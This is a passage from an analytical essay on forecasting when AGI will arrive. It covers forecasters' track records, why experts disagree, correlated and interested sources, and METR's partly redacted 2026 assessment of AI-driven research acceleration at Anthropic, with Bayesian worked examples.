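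Superforecasters and the public underestimated the pace of AI progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it by less. By Todd's account, the leaders of AI companies were the main group that was too optimistic, and only slightly. Someone who assumed that anything they promised in six months would take six to eighteen months would have done well. This assessment is less exact than the rest of his scoring because executives seldom state a measurable outcome and a date. Todd also chose which forecasts to compare, though he included his own failures.

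AI's progress in mathematics surprised nearly everyone. In the 2024 survey of AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. Todd had given this a 7% chance by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few to predict such progress. He made his forecast in July 2025, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called it "pure fantasy".

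Most forecasters did expect AI to have had no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and they were right.

### Whether short-run accuracy carries over

The misses in mathematics, programming and revenue should be counted together as evidence that forecasters are too cautious, because Todd traces most of his own errors to one uncertainty. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often forecast a rate halfway between the old trend and the new one. The new trend held, so all his estimates that depended on it were too low. Anyone who made the same compromise in effect made one mistake. Todd had corrected his by the end of 2025, and making the forecasts of people who have already updated several years more optimistic would correct the same mistake twice.

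Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compared survey participants who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 with those who expected it later. The two groups did about equally well on questions about 2025. The second group did slightly better, but chance could account for the difference. The results therefore give almost no reason to trust forecasters with short timelines over those with long ones, or the reverse. Lifland and Erdil, for example, disagree mainly about what follows from better benchmark scores, which the scores themselves can't settle.

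A large enough surprise can still count against a long timeline. A forecaster who put AGI in 2060 because she thought original mathematics was decades away no longer has that reason, and should move her forecast earlier. The same surprise doesn't affect the forecast of someone who chose 2060 because robots and factories take a long time to build.

Superforecasters earned their reputation on subjects other than AI. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that most of them qualified through geopolitical tournaments and the rest through a public forecasting website, and that research has found their accuracy on such questions persists for years. Those questions usually resolve within months, and many have a long history of similar cases, such as elections or ceasefires. Hadshar notes that there is little evidence that the skill extends to technical fields, distant dates or unprecedented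 events. Forecasts of AI benchmarks have since provided some evidence, and superforecasters did worse on them than specialists. Superforecasters may still be better at noticing when specialists are carried away by enthusiasm for their subject, but nobody has yet been able to test this for AGI.

The tournament had the same difficulty with its own long-range questions, since rewards could not wait until 2100. It used reciprocal scoring, which pays people for predicting what other skilled forecasters will say. This encourages effort, but if the other forecasters share a blind spot, a participant without it will score worse by reporting their own forecast.

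### Why forecasters don't converge

In 1976 the game theorist Robert Aumann proved that if two people have the same prior, and their current probabilities for some event are common knowledge between them, those probabilities must be equal. Common knowledge is a strong condition, because each must know the other's probability, know that the other knows hers, know that the other knows that she knows, and so on without end.

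The two experts from earlier each moved from 10% to 25% after separate observations. Suppose they announce their new figures, and each knows where the other started and trusts the other to reason correctly. Each can then work out how strong the other's evidence was and combine it with her own, so both move to 50% without either saying what she observed.

Even ideal reasoners can agree without pooling their information, though. Suppose two people each toss a coin, look only at their own, and estimate the chance that the coins match. Both will say 50% whatever they see, so neither learns anything from the other's estimate, although their two observations together would show whether the coins match.

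Forecasters of AGI don't meet the theorem's first condition, because they start from different priors. Ada started at 50% and Ben at 10%, so they may still disagree after an honest discussion. If Ada hears Ben say 25% without knowing his prior, she can't tell whether he has weak evidence for AGI or strong evidence and a low prior. Background may also affect forecasts. In all three surveys that Grace and colleagues compared, researchers who took their first degree in Asia expected machines to master every task significantly sooner than those who took it in North America. Both groups publish in the same places and read the same papers, so differences in evidence probably don't explain the whole gap.

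Forecasters also can't assume that everyone reasons correctly. Someone who has seen the superforecasters' two growth figures can't treat each number as a precise measure of what the superforecasters know.

Over months of argument in the persuasion tournament, the spread of the superforecasters' median dates for advanced AI shrank by 38%, while the AI specialists' spread grew by 35%. On the question of when Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists, the superforecasters' spread shrank by 42% and the specialists' tripled. Only nine specialists answered the first question and five the second, so one or two people could have caused the growth. The superforecasters' convergence is a firmer result, but it doesn't necessarily mean they were approaching the truth, because their payment depended on predicting one another's forecasts.

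### Reasons and shared sources

A reader given only a date can't tell whether the forecaster has seen METR's latest results or double-counted an old argument, or whether new events should change the date. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, discusses an extreme case. The annual *State of AI Report* for 2026 predicts "AGI 2027" without defining AGI, so nobody will be able to grade the prediction. By contrast, the report set a threshold for its forecast about AI agents that shop for people. In its strict yearly grading of its own predictions, it marked that forecast down because the agents had not reached the specified 5% of online sales, even though such shopping had begun.

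LEAP also collects experts' reasons, which ran to more than 460,000 words over the first three surveys. But the median time experts spent on a whole survey was 44 minutes, and a survey contains many questions. Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil had each spent hundreds of hours on a single question. The panel's forecast of 2050 is therefore mostly a record of quick judgements by knowledgeable people. Spending more time doesn't guarantee accuracy, and the forecasts of those three were decades apart. The panel's judgements may still be worth having because its members have no model to defend.

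Forecasters' stated reasons also show when two forecasts rest on the same evidence. The main arguments the tournament's teams gave for short timelines included Cotra's biological anchors, Karnofsky's forecasts and the fact that other people's forecasts had recently moved earlier. A reader who consults Cotra, Karnofsky and the tournament is therefore relying partly on Cotra's work each time. Treating other people's recent changes as evidence is worse, because forecasters who update on one another's updates can move a long way on a single piece of news.

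The size of this effect is easy to underestimate. If n forecasters' errors all have the same spread, and any two of them have correlation c, then averaging their forecasts is only as good as averaging

**n/(1 + (n − 1)c)**

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.1, the 2,778 researchers of the 2023 survey are worth ten independent forecasters. With 0.5, they are worth two. A large sample pins down what AI researchers think on average, as Grace and colleagues point out about their own narrow confidence interval, but it hardly reduces the errors they have in common.

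Sarma and colleagues find the move towards earlier dates more convincing because surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power all show it. They describe these approaches as independent, which is an overstatement. Metaculus forecasters read the models, the modellers set their parameters partly by judgement, and the surveyed researchers had all just seen ChatGPT. The agreement is some evidence that the news was important, but it doesn't amount to three separate confirmations of the date.

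### What witnesses stand to gain

A chief executive who says AGI is two years away is also talking to investors and to engineers he wants to hire, so he might well say it even if AGI were far off. That lowers the likelihood ratio of his statement, but Todd found that company leaders were only a little too optimistic, which is a reason to keep the ratio above 1.

Other experts have interests too. An academic who predicts that AGI will arrive soon risks looking foolish if it doesn't, but she risks very little by naming a late date, because she will probably have retired by then. A safety researcher's work seems more urgent if AGI is close. Selection also affects the answers, even if everyone answers honestly, because people who expect AGI soon are more likely to join the companies trying to build it or the organisations trying to make it safe. A survey of everyone at such a place therefore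 partly reflects who chose to work there.

A statement deserves more weight when it goes against the speaker's interests. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed a statement about automated AI research. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) says that the leading companies "believe they could be close to automating AI research", and asks the American government to support international tools for deliberately slowing that development. People whose shares gain value from fast progress have no obvious financial reason to ask for this. An executive might still do so because warnings about a product's power also advertise it, or because regulation can protect established companies from new competitors. But these motives are a strained explanation for the signatures of more than a thousand employees, many of whom could have stayed silent without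 penalty.

The signatures are good evidence that the belief is sincere and widely held inside the companies. They are weaker evidence that it is correct, because colleagues share information and habits of thought, and a thousand signatures may carry only as much weight as a handful of independent opinions. They would be stronger evidence if outsiders could examine the material that convinced the signers, but most of it is confidential.

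## Private evidence from inside AI companies

Forecasters were arguing about secret reasons for expecting AGI long before the employees' statement of 2026. In *The AI Timelines Scam* (2019), the AI researcher Jessica Taylor described an unnamed organisation that thought AGI would probably arrive within twenty years and kept many of its reasons secret, on the grounds that anyone who learned them could build AGI sooner. A colleague of Taylor's called this a very good lie because nobody could disprove it, and Taylor thought a lie was the most likely explanation. She argued that predicting AGI soon attracts money and that people who publicly doubted such predictions faced pressure from their own field.

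Several readers replied that the secrecy could be sincere. Someone who expects AGI soon because two techniques would work well together can't explain her forecast without giving others the idea of combining them. One commenter compared this to physicists discussing in public whether nuclear weapons were possible. This explanation is plausible, but a dishonest organisation could offer it just as easily, so the secrecy is hardly evidence either way.

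Outsiders who guess at hidden reasons can be badly wrong. Another commenter recalled that the American government justified the Space Shuttle by savings it was obviously never going to achieve. Soviet planners assumed the Americans were acting rationally and must have a secret use for the Shuttle, so they built a copy. A reader who assumes that a confident organisation must have good private reasons is making the same kind of inference.

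Other replies concerned incentives. Universities and think tanks also gain when people believe a new technology is dangerous and needs expert guidance. Researchers who had lived through earlier collapses in AI funding, however, worried about hype, and many regarded long timelines as the respectable view. Taylor accepted that there was also pressure towards mainstream opinions. None of these incentives is a reason to believe the opposite of what an interested party says.

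The most practical suggestion was that a forecaster could publish her whole distribution and say what share of it rests on reasons she won't disclose. Stating likelihood ratios would make this more exact. Suppose she starts at 10%, her public reasons have a combined ratio of 3, and her private reasons have a combined ratio of 4. She can report 25% based on her public reasons and 57% based on all of them, and a reader who doesn't trust her can use the 25% figure.

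Six years later, a commenter who had expected public enthusiasm for AI to turn into a backlash wrote that they had been far too pessimistic about AI's practical effects. AI's promoters, whatever their incentives, had been right in 2019 that most people underrated it. The organisation's secret reasons could still have been poor, even if its forecast proves correct. But anyone who pushed their forecast later because the people predicting early dates were self-interested would have made a mistake.

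One participant pointed out that two people who don't trust each other can look for a third person they both trust. In 2026 METR tried to be that third party.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training computation, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing the data. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR got better access than it had expected, although Anthropic could turn down individual requests. METR did not request or receive access to the unreleased models.

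Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main published support for this conclusion is a version of Epoch's capabilities index that Anthropic runs on its own models, including unreleased ones. METR estimated that scores on this index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

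That interval understates the uncertainty because it covers only errors in each model's score. When METR changed its assumptions about how the difficulty of tasks is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. An estimate of 1.1 would mean almost no acceleration. When METR included models from every developer, the estimate was 1.4. METR suggested that this figure was lower either because Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was, or because Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

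In August, Anthropic said that it did not plan to release Model 2, an internal system that appeared to be more powerful than its best public model, Mythos (Axios, *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026). In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks the internal models rule out the possibility that Mythos was a single jump and the rate of progress otherwise stayed the same, which one could still argue from public models alone. Mowshowitz also notes that adding the latest internal model raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

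A single jump would bring a forecast forward by a fixed number of months, whereas with a steeper slope the gain would grow every year. Both may have happened. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, had an AI redraw METR's graph in several ways and found that the points also fit a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one. Publishing the scores lets outsiders run checks like this, although they have to accept the scores of models they can't test.

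METR was confident that faster growth in training computation had not caused the acceleration. It thought factors other than AI had probably been important in late 2025, and that by October 2026 AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the speed-up. That figure is a guess, and Anthropic's staff did not agree on a figure either. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that would take a day or two to program, but now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

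METR also found that AI could not yet, on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training, though researchers described early signs of such contributions. It saw no obvious obstacle to further acceleration over the next year (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*).

### What Anthropic withheld

Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the assessment. METR could disclose that information was redacted and say whether its findings depended on that information. METR reported that it had been free to share its main conclusions, but that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. The removed material included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

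Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. Taylor's unnamed organisation gave the same reason in 2019. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive. METR reported Anthropic's reason without endorsing it, and wrote that readers had to rely on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal."

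Outsiders can see the benchmark trend and argue about its slope, but Cotra points out that METR's reasons for attributing most of the speed-up to AI are redacted, and Mowshowitz notes that the analysis of bottlenecks is too. These redacted parts matter most for timelines. If AI caused the acceleration, better AI should cause more of it, but there is little reason to expect an acceleration caused by hiring or a new training method to reinforce itself.

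Anthropic's reporting shows how much a reader can miss when a company summarises private evidence. Under its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for its own development of dangerous systems, AI has "dramatically accelerated" progress if capabilities are advancing twice as fast as the best sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and if AI is plausibly the cause. In the public version of its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, Anthropic reported that AI had substantially sped up its research but had not yet doubled the pace.

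METR read the private version, which was less definite. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate in it was just below 2. The company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated from the private report that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Both phrases are accurate, but a reader of the public version could reasonably have imagined 1.3 or 1.5, and would not have known that the company was so close to its own threshold.

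The public version did include some warning. Benzinga (2026) reported that Anthropic said it was less confident than before, because its most concrete tests were becoming too easy to measure further improvement. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, called the document a moderately positive surprise, assuming the company was not silently omitting the worst of it. In this case the company omitted a matter of degree that the policy depended on.

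METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published alongside the main assessment, that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. By November, Anthropic was telling prospective shareholders that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra interpreted METR's results to mean that Anthropic had already met that threshold.

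### From doubled progress to tenfold labour

Cotra, who works at METR but saw only the public version, also estimated that Anthropic's researchers must be working about ten times faster if AI has doubled the pace of progress. An outsider can follow every step of her reasoning.

She starts from effective computation, which is training computation multiplied by the efficiency of the software. The growth rates of the two therefore add up. AI has not made the supply of computation grow faster, so all the extra speed has to come from software. If software normally provides a share s of progress, and AI makes overall progress A times as fast, software has to improve

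**(A − 1 + s)/s times as fast**

When A is 2, this is 3 if software normally provides half of progress, and 2.5 if it provides two thirds. Cotra thinks 2.5 to 3 is reasonable, but widens the range to 2 to 3 because the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it are both uncertain.

Her next assumption is about how researchers improve software. They need labour to think of ideas and program them, and computation to test them. Cotra uses a Cobb-Douglas function, a standard formula in economics, in which the rate of software progress is proportional to

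**labour^λ × experimental computation^(1 − λ)**

She treats labour and computation as similarly important, so λ is one half. If computation for experiments grows as before, labour has to rise by the square of the required software speed-up. A speed-up of 2 to 3 times therefore requires 4 to 9 times as much labour.

The table assumes that software normally provides half of progress, and shows how the answer changes with the other assumptions. The rows from 1.2 to 2.4 cover the range that METR's figures imply for AI's own contribution, and 2 is Cotra's starting point.

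| AI multiplies overall progress by | Labour matters more (λ = 0.7) | Equal importance (λ = 0.5) | Computation matters more (λ = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 3.1 |
| 1.7 | 3.5 | 5.8 | 19 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 9 | 39 |
| 2.4 | 6.7 | 14 | 86 |

The last step accounts for ideas getting harder to find. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, while the number of human researchers grows at about its old rate, so AI has to help more and more to maintain the new pace. Suppose software efficiency normally doubles twice a year, and each doubling makes the next one require 20% more labour. After six months at triple speed, researchers would have completed two more doublings than at the normal pace. Maintaining triple speed would then require a thirteenfold uplift instead of a ninefold one. For reasons like this, Cotra raises her range of 4 to 9 to a rough figure of 10, and says the truth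 could be substantially higher or lower.

By a tenfold uplift she means that it is as if researchers did everything ten times faster, including reading and talking. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* calls this "serial labor acceleration". This is a much stronger claim than saying that AI is equivalent to having ten times as many staff, because extra staff would get in one another's way. The post describes even a fourfold uplift of this kind, which Anthropic's employees reported for Mythos, as very unlikely.

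Cotra notes that 10 is close to 12, the average answer Anthropic's staff gave in October when asked how much faster the best internal model made them at their own work. This agreement adds little support, because the staff answered informal Slack polls with emoji, and METR regarded the result as very loose evidence. Developers in METR's 2025 trial had been wrong even about whether AI was speeding them up.

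An estimate based on more public data gives a much looser bound. Anthropic said that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), also at METR, inferred from this that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' effective output, assuming that a line of code was worth as much as before. Some of his colleagues disagree with his assumptions and his conclusion.

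The weakest part of Cotra's calculation is the assumption that AI caused the acceleration, because she relies on METR's claim that it did. Her calculation converts whatever acceleration AI has caused into an uplift, but it can't show that AI caused any. Davidson (2026, *Updates from METR report*) thinks that some of the recent speed-up came from progress becoming easier, for instance through reinforcement learning. To the extent that it did, researchers needed less extra labour than Cotra's formula implies.

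Davidson has also used the assessment to test the Cobb-Douglas step. If extra labour has already doubled the pace of progress without faster growth in computation, then some economists are wrong to think that computation limits research so strictly that extra labour would make little difference. Computation could still become a limit later, when researchers have far more ideas than they can test. He therefore became much more confident that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderately more confident that progress would then accelerate all the way to superintelligence. He expects full automation to make progress two to three times as fast even without a runaway acceleration.

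### What a hidden verdict is worth

Readers who can't see the evidence behind METR's conclusion can still treat the conclusion itself as evidence. Suppose an evaluator would endorse a claim one time in four if it were false. The chance that she would endorse it if it were true can't exceed 100%, so her endorsement can at most quadruple a reader's odds that the claim is true, however strong the evidence she has seen.

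A reader who has studied the public graph might give a 30% probability to the claim that AI causes most of Anthropic's acceleration. Suppose that if the claim is true, there is a 60% chance that the company's files contain strong evidence for it and a 20% chance that they contain moderate evidence. If it is false, the chances are 5% and 10%. Strong evidence then has a likelihood ratio of 12, and moderate evidence has a ratio of 2. The evaluator endorses the claim whether the evidence is strong or moderate.

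Someone who read strong evidence in the files would move from 30% to 84%, and someone who read moderate evidence would move to 46%. The reader knows only that the evaluator endorsed the claim. An endorsement had an 80% chance of happening if the claim is true and a 15% chance if it is false, which gives a likelihood ratio of 5.3, so she should move to 70%. Even if she completely trusts the evaluator's honesty and competence, she should generally not adopt the evaluator's own probability, because she doesn't know whether the evaluator saw strong or moderate evidence.

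For several different arrangements, the next table shows the chance that the reader sees an endorsement of the kind described, and her probability after seeing it if she started at 30%. The row with three evaluators assumes that they make mistakes independently.

| Arrangement | If the claim is true | If it is false | Likelihood ratio | Reader's new probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent evaluator with full access | 80% | 15% | 5.3 | 70% |
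| Evaluator reads only the company's own report | 70% | 35% | 2.0 | 46% |
| One chance in four that the evaluator says what the company wants | 85% | 36% | 2.3 | 50% |
| Company invites three evaluators and publishes one endorsement | 99% | 39% | 2.6 | 52% |
| Company redacts 90% of moderate evidence and 30% of strong | 36% | 10.5% | 3.4 | 60% |
| Company redacts 30% of moderate evidence and 90% of strong | 60% | 7.5% | 8.0 | 77% |

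In the last two rows, the reader sees an endorsement with its grounds redacted, and how she should interpret it depends on why companies redact. Redactions make an endorsement less convincing if the company mainly hides weak grounds, and more convincing if it mainly hides valuable secrets, because strong evidence that AI speeds up research is also likely to be useful to competitors. Anthropic's explanation fits the second case. But Anthropic would probably also want to hide its training methods and plans if AI were contributing very little, so the redactions should not make anyone much more or less convinced.

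A right to veto publication, by contrast, doesn't weaken a single evaluator's published endorsement as evidence, because the company would have published that endorsement anyway. But if nothing is published, readers have reason to suspect that the verdict was unwelcome. If readers don't know that the evaluation took place, or how many others there were, they face the same problem as with the company that publishes only the best of its ten tests.

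METR has worked with Anthropic on quite different terms. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) used only the company's internal report as a source. Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it, but it redacted nothing. In the acceleration assessment, METR saw far more, while readers saw a much smaller proportion of what mattered. Deeper access makes a false endorsement less likely, but it also gives the company more to withhold from readers, so a more reliable evaluation can be harder to check.

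Access was still incomplete in the autumn. Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computation between safety and capabilities before METR had reached a conclusion. METR disclosed that one member of its team had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed that person's work. It also said that it might lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) said evaluators shouldn't hold the company's shares or depend on it financially or operationally. An evaluator that takes no money from a company still depends on it if it needs to be invited back.

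METR's record is some reassurance that it doesn't simply endorse what Anthropic tells it. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was very low, but said the report did not adequately support that conclusion. The staff survey was small and poorly framed, and Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR would probably have rejected the conclusion based on the report alone, but other evidence persuaded it, including its own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field.

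The February report relied heavily on non-public evidence, and METR said in its May review, *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, that it had not examined whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out. By November, METR was telling readers much more about what was missing.

It is also unclear which verdict Anthropic would have wanted. A company about to sell shares benefits from a reputation for rapid progress. But a finding of doubled speed triggers Anthropic's own safety policy and strengthens the case for regulation, and in August the company had chosen the more modest description. Mowshowitz adds that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration. An evaluator is less likely to be repeating what somebody wanted to hear if she didn't expect the result and her host had recently played it down. For these reasons I would put the false-endorsement rate nearer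 15% than 35%, but there is no record of similar evaluations from which to measure it.

 A reader who puts it at 35% should treat the verdict as only about twice as likely if the claim is true.

Cotra (2026) proposed a standard for work of this kind in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, about six weeks before METR published the assessment. Under this standard, readers will generally have to trust that evaluators aren't lying, but as far as possible they shouldn't have to trust the evaluators' judgement on difficult scientific questions. Publishing the evidence also lets other scientists find out which evaluators are competent, and makes it harder for companies to choose friendly ones. The published benchmark analysis comes fairly close to this standard, but the 80% attribution to AI does not, because it is a judgement on a difficult question and its main grounds are not public.

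A second evaluator with access to the same files could test that judgement without revealing secrets to competitors. If the two agreed, readers would have less reason to fear that METR had misread the evidence. Both evaluators would still depend on Anthropic for the files, so errors or omissions in them could mislead both in the same way.

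## Whether a forecast can rest on public evidence alone

Even with a second evaluator, the public would have to take part of the case for short timelines on trust. Some critics think forecasters should leave out evidence the public cannot check. The evidence that remains depends on the forecaster's rule for deciding what to admit.

An open rule lets a forecaster use everything she knows, including confidential files and her own hunches. A public rule lets her use only what people have said publicly, including claims whose grounds they can't reveal. A strict rule lets her use only measurements that others can repeat and arguments that others can check. The computer-checked proofs of 2026 count under all three rules. METR's conclusion that AI caused most of the speed-up at Anthropic doesn't count under the strict rule, because its main grounds are secret. Most readers have no confidential files,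 so the open and public rules are nearly the same for them.

### One forecast under three rules

Davidson's base rates are a published starting point. His 8% chance of AGI by 2036 falls to 4.6% now that 2025 has passed without it. Davidson also gave AGI a 13% chance by 2060 and a 20% chance by 2100, as Karnofsky reports in *Forecasting transformative AI* (2021). The same adjustment lowers these figures to about 10% and 17%, leaving an 83% chance that AGI arrives after 2100 or never.

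The other inputs are only illustrative. Suppose that, compared with a world where AGI arrives after 2100 or never, the public measurements and proofs were 20 times as likely to appear by now if AGI arrives by 2036, 10 times as likely if it arrives between 2037 and 2060, and three times as likely if it arrives between 2061 and 2100. METR's conclusion was four times as likely if AGI arrives by 2030 as it was if AGI arrives after 2036, and twice as likely if it arrives between 2031 and 2036. The forecaster multiplies her prior for each period by the factors for that period, then rescales the results to total 100%.

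An insider who has read the files should use them in place of METR's conclusion, because using both would count the same evidence twice. Her factors for the two early periods are 12 and 4 if the files contain strong evidence, and 2 and 1.5 if the evidence is moderate. The table spreads the probability evenly within each period.

| Evidence the forecaster uses | Chance of AGI by the end of 2036 | Median | 25th to 75th percentile |
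|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson's prior alone | 4.6% | After 2100 | After 2100 |
| Strict rule | 37% | 2051 | 2033 to after 2100 |
| Public rule | 62% | 2034 | 2029 to 2063 |
| Open rule, strong files | 81% | 2030 | 2028 to 2035 |
| Open rule, moderate files | 50% | 2037 | 2031 to after 2100 |

Adding METR's conclusion raises the chance of AGI by 2036 from 37% to 62%. This is a better measure of the change than the median, which moves 17 years earlier and exaggerates it. The strict forecast has little probability in any one year between 2037 and 2060, so a modest shift in belief moves its median a long way.

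Private evidence can lengthen a timeline. An insider who finds only moderate evidence ends up with a later and wider forecast than a member of the public who knows only METR's conclusion. The strict rule also excludes some evidence for long timelines, because outsiders can't repeat the measurements behind it. For example, Naam used figures from OpenAI and Google to argue that AI does much worse on real work than on benchmarks.

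A forecaster who excludes evidence is left with her prior, which need not favour a late date. The first row of the table is late because Davidson's central prior is late. His range for the probability of AGI was 1% to 18% by 2036, 3% to 25% by 2060 and 5% to 35% by 2100. If the figures at the top of the range shrink in proportion to the central ones, the strict rule gives a median of 2036. The figures at the bottom give a median after 2100. Excluding the evidence for short timelines therefore doesn't show that AGI is decades away unless the forecaster can also justify a low prior.

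The strict rule doesn't remove judgement either. Anyone can repeat the measurements, but it takes judgement to decide that the results are 20 times as likely if AGI is near as if it is not. Two people who follow the rule exactly could choose 5 and 50 instead.

### Whether weak evidence counts

In January 2026 a critic complained on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for people trying to do the most good with their money and careers, that many arguments for short timelines contain no evidence. The critic used "evidence" to mean studies that had withstood wide scrutiny and replication, as in evidence-based policy, but didn't always require peer review before publication.

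One of the critic's complaints was that *AI 2027* and the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, persuade readers partly through fiction, and a coherent story can seem probable even when it isn't. The critic described a parable from the book in which a king threatens to kill alchemists who fail to make gold. The critic first took the gold to stand for godlike AI, which companies would go bankrupt trying to build, but Yudkowsky and Soares meant it to stand for making AI safe.

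The critic also distrusted ad hoc models, and compared them to city politicians' budgets for a new railway. Supporters and opponents each adjust the passenger numbers until the project looks good or bad, and ordinary citizens can't find the fault. The critic objected that forecasters use evidence for one thing as evidence for another, for instance by treating progress on METR's programming tasks as progress towards doing every kind of work. The critic also considered AGI so unlike current progress that predicting it was an extraordinary claim and required extraordinary evidence.

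The complaint about mismatched evidence is the most useful, because it gives a specific reason to lower a likelihood ratio. The complaint about stories holds for the fiction itself, since people could write an equally gripping scenario whether or not AGI was near. But neither complaint shows that the likelihood ratio of the METR trend is exactly 1.

The critic's main opponent in the comments agreed that advocates of short timelines often overstated their evidence, but said that weak evidence should be given less weight rather than ignored. The opponent argued that the critic had made limited evidence sound like no evidence by calling only rigorous studies "evidence". The opponent added that keeping the status quo is also a decision with consequences, and that the better-understood option isn't always better. For example, a stock that will probably return between 0% and 10% may be a better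 investment than one that will almost certainly return between 1% and 2%.

The critic replied that without a minimum standard, people could call anything evidence. Creationists, for example, could cite the complexity of life. Giving such evidence little weight solves this problem without a minimum standard, since biologists also expect complex life and its existence therefore hardly favours creationism. The critic's better reply was that donors who don't spend their money on AI needn't leave it idle, because they can spend it on projects with proven benefits.

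Another commenter raised a statistical reason to prefer those projects. Someone who picks the option with the highest estimated benefit will tend to pick one she has overestimated, especially if the estimates are noisy. Suppose true benefits vary around an average with standard deviation τ, her estimates have errors with standard deviation σ, and both are normally distributed. Her best guess should then keep only this fraction of an estimate's distance from the average:

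**τ²/(τ² + σ²)**

If τ is 1, the fraction is a half when σ is 1, about 1/100 when σ is 10, and about 1/10,000 when σ is 100. So the commenter's rule of thumb, that an option ten times less certain deserves a hundredth of the weight, is roughly right if both estimates are very noisy. A discount this severe would undermine many enthusiastic estimates of the value of work on AI. But the fraction never reaches zero, so the formula supports the critic's caution but not the critic's minimum standard.

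### Whether governments may use the numbers

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that governments, unlike donors gambling with their own money, can restrict what other people do and therefore need a probability they can justify to the public. They hold that the state shouldn't limit people's freedom based on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They are writing about the probability that AI will cause human extinction, but much of their argument also applies to timelines.

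Narayanan and Kapoor know of only three ways to persuade a sceptic of a probability. An insurer uses induction, by counting accidents among similar drivers. Astronomers combine induction with deduction to estimate the risk from large asteroids, because they have observed thousands of small impacts and understand how size relates to frequency. Without similar cases or a reliable theory, a forecaster can offer only a subjective probability, which they regard as a guess. In the 2022 persuasion tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the risk of extinction by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters put it close to zero.

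Narayanan and Kapoor show that a forecaster's good record can hide large errors about rare events, which makes the record a weaker reason to trust their guesses. They imagine two forecasters who always know the true probability, one of whom never reports a probability below 1%. The better forecaster would need about a hundred million forecasts to have a 95% chance of coming out ahead on the usual logarithmic score, and about a trillion on the Brier score, another common measure.

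This difficulty mostly disappears for timelines, where the disputed probabilities are seldom tiny. If a forecaster gives 50% to events that happen 20% of the time, a better-calibrated rival needs about two dozen forecasts to beat her on the logarithmic score with 95% confidence. But those forecasts have to be about other milestones, since AGI arrives only once. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that skill at predicting AI milestones is some evidence of future skill, if the milestones are clear and important. They agreed with Metaculus's 96% forecast of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040, but only because the question defined parity by exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. They thought parity in that sense meant little for policy.

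Timeline forecasts also have more of an inductive and deductive basis than extinction forecasts. Davidson reasons inductively from past technologies, and Cotra reasons deductively from estimates of the brain's computation. Still, Narayanan and Kapoor consider the assumptions behind brain comparisons far shakier than those behind asteroid forecasts. Davidson's induction seems shaky too, since the highest probability in his range for AGI by 2036 is eighteen times the lowest.

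Hickman (2024), in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, replied that people who refuse to give probabilities still rely on them. Narayanan and Kapoor want policies that would help even if the risk is "negligible", and they think restricting AI development would probably increase the risk. Both statements involve unstated probabilities. Hickman, who worked at Metaculus, also described its forecast of a Russian invasion of Ukraine, which rose from 34% in mid-December 2021, when one magazine wrote that Moscow probably wouldn't attack, to 70% on 11 February, thirteen days before the invasion. This is a good argument for using numbers instead of vague words, but it does little to show that AGI forecasts are accurate, because wars have many precedents.

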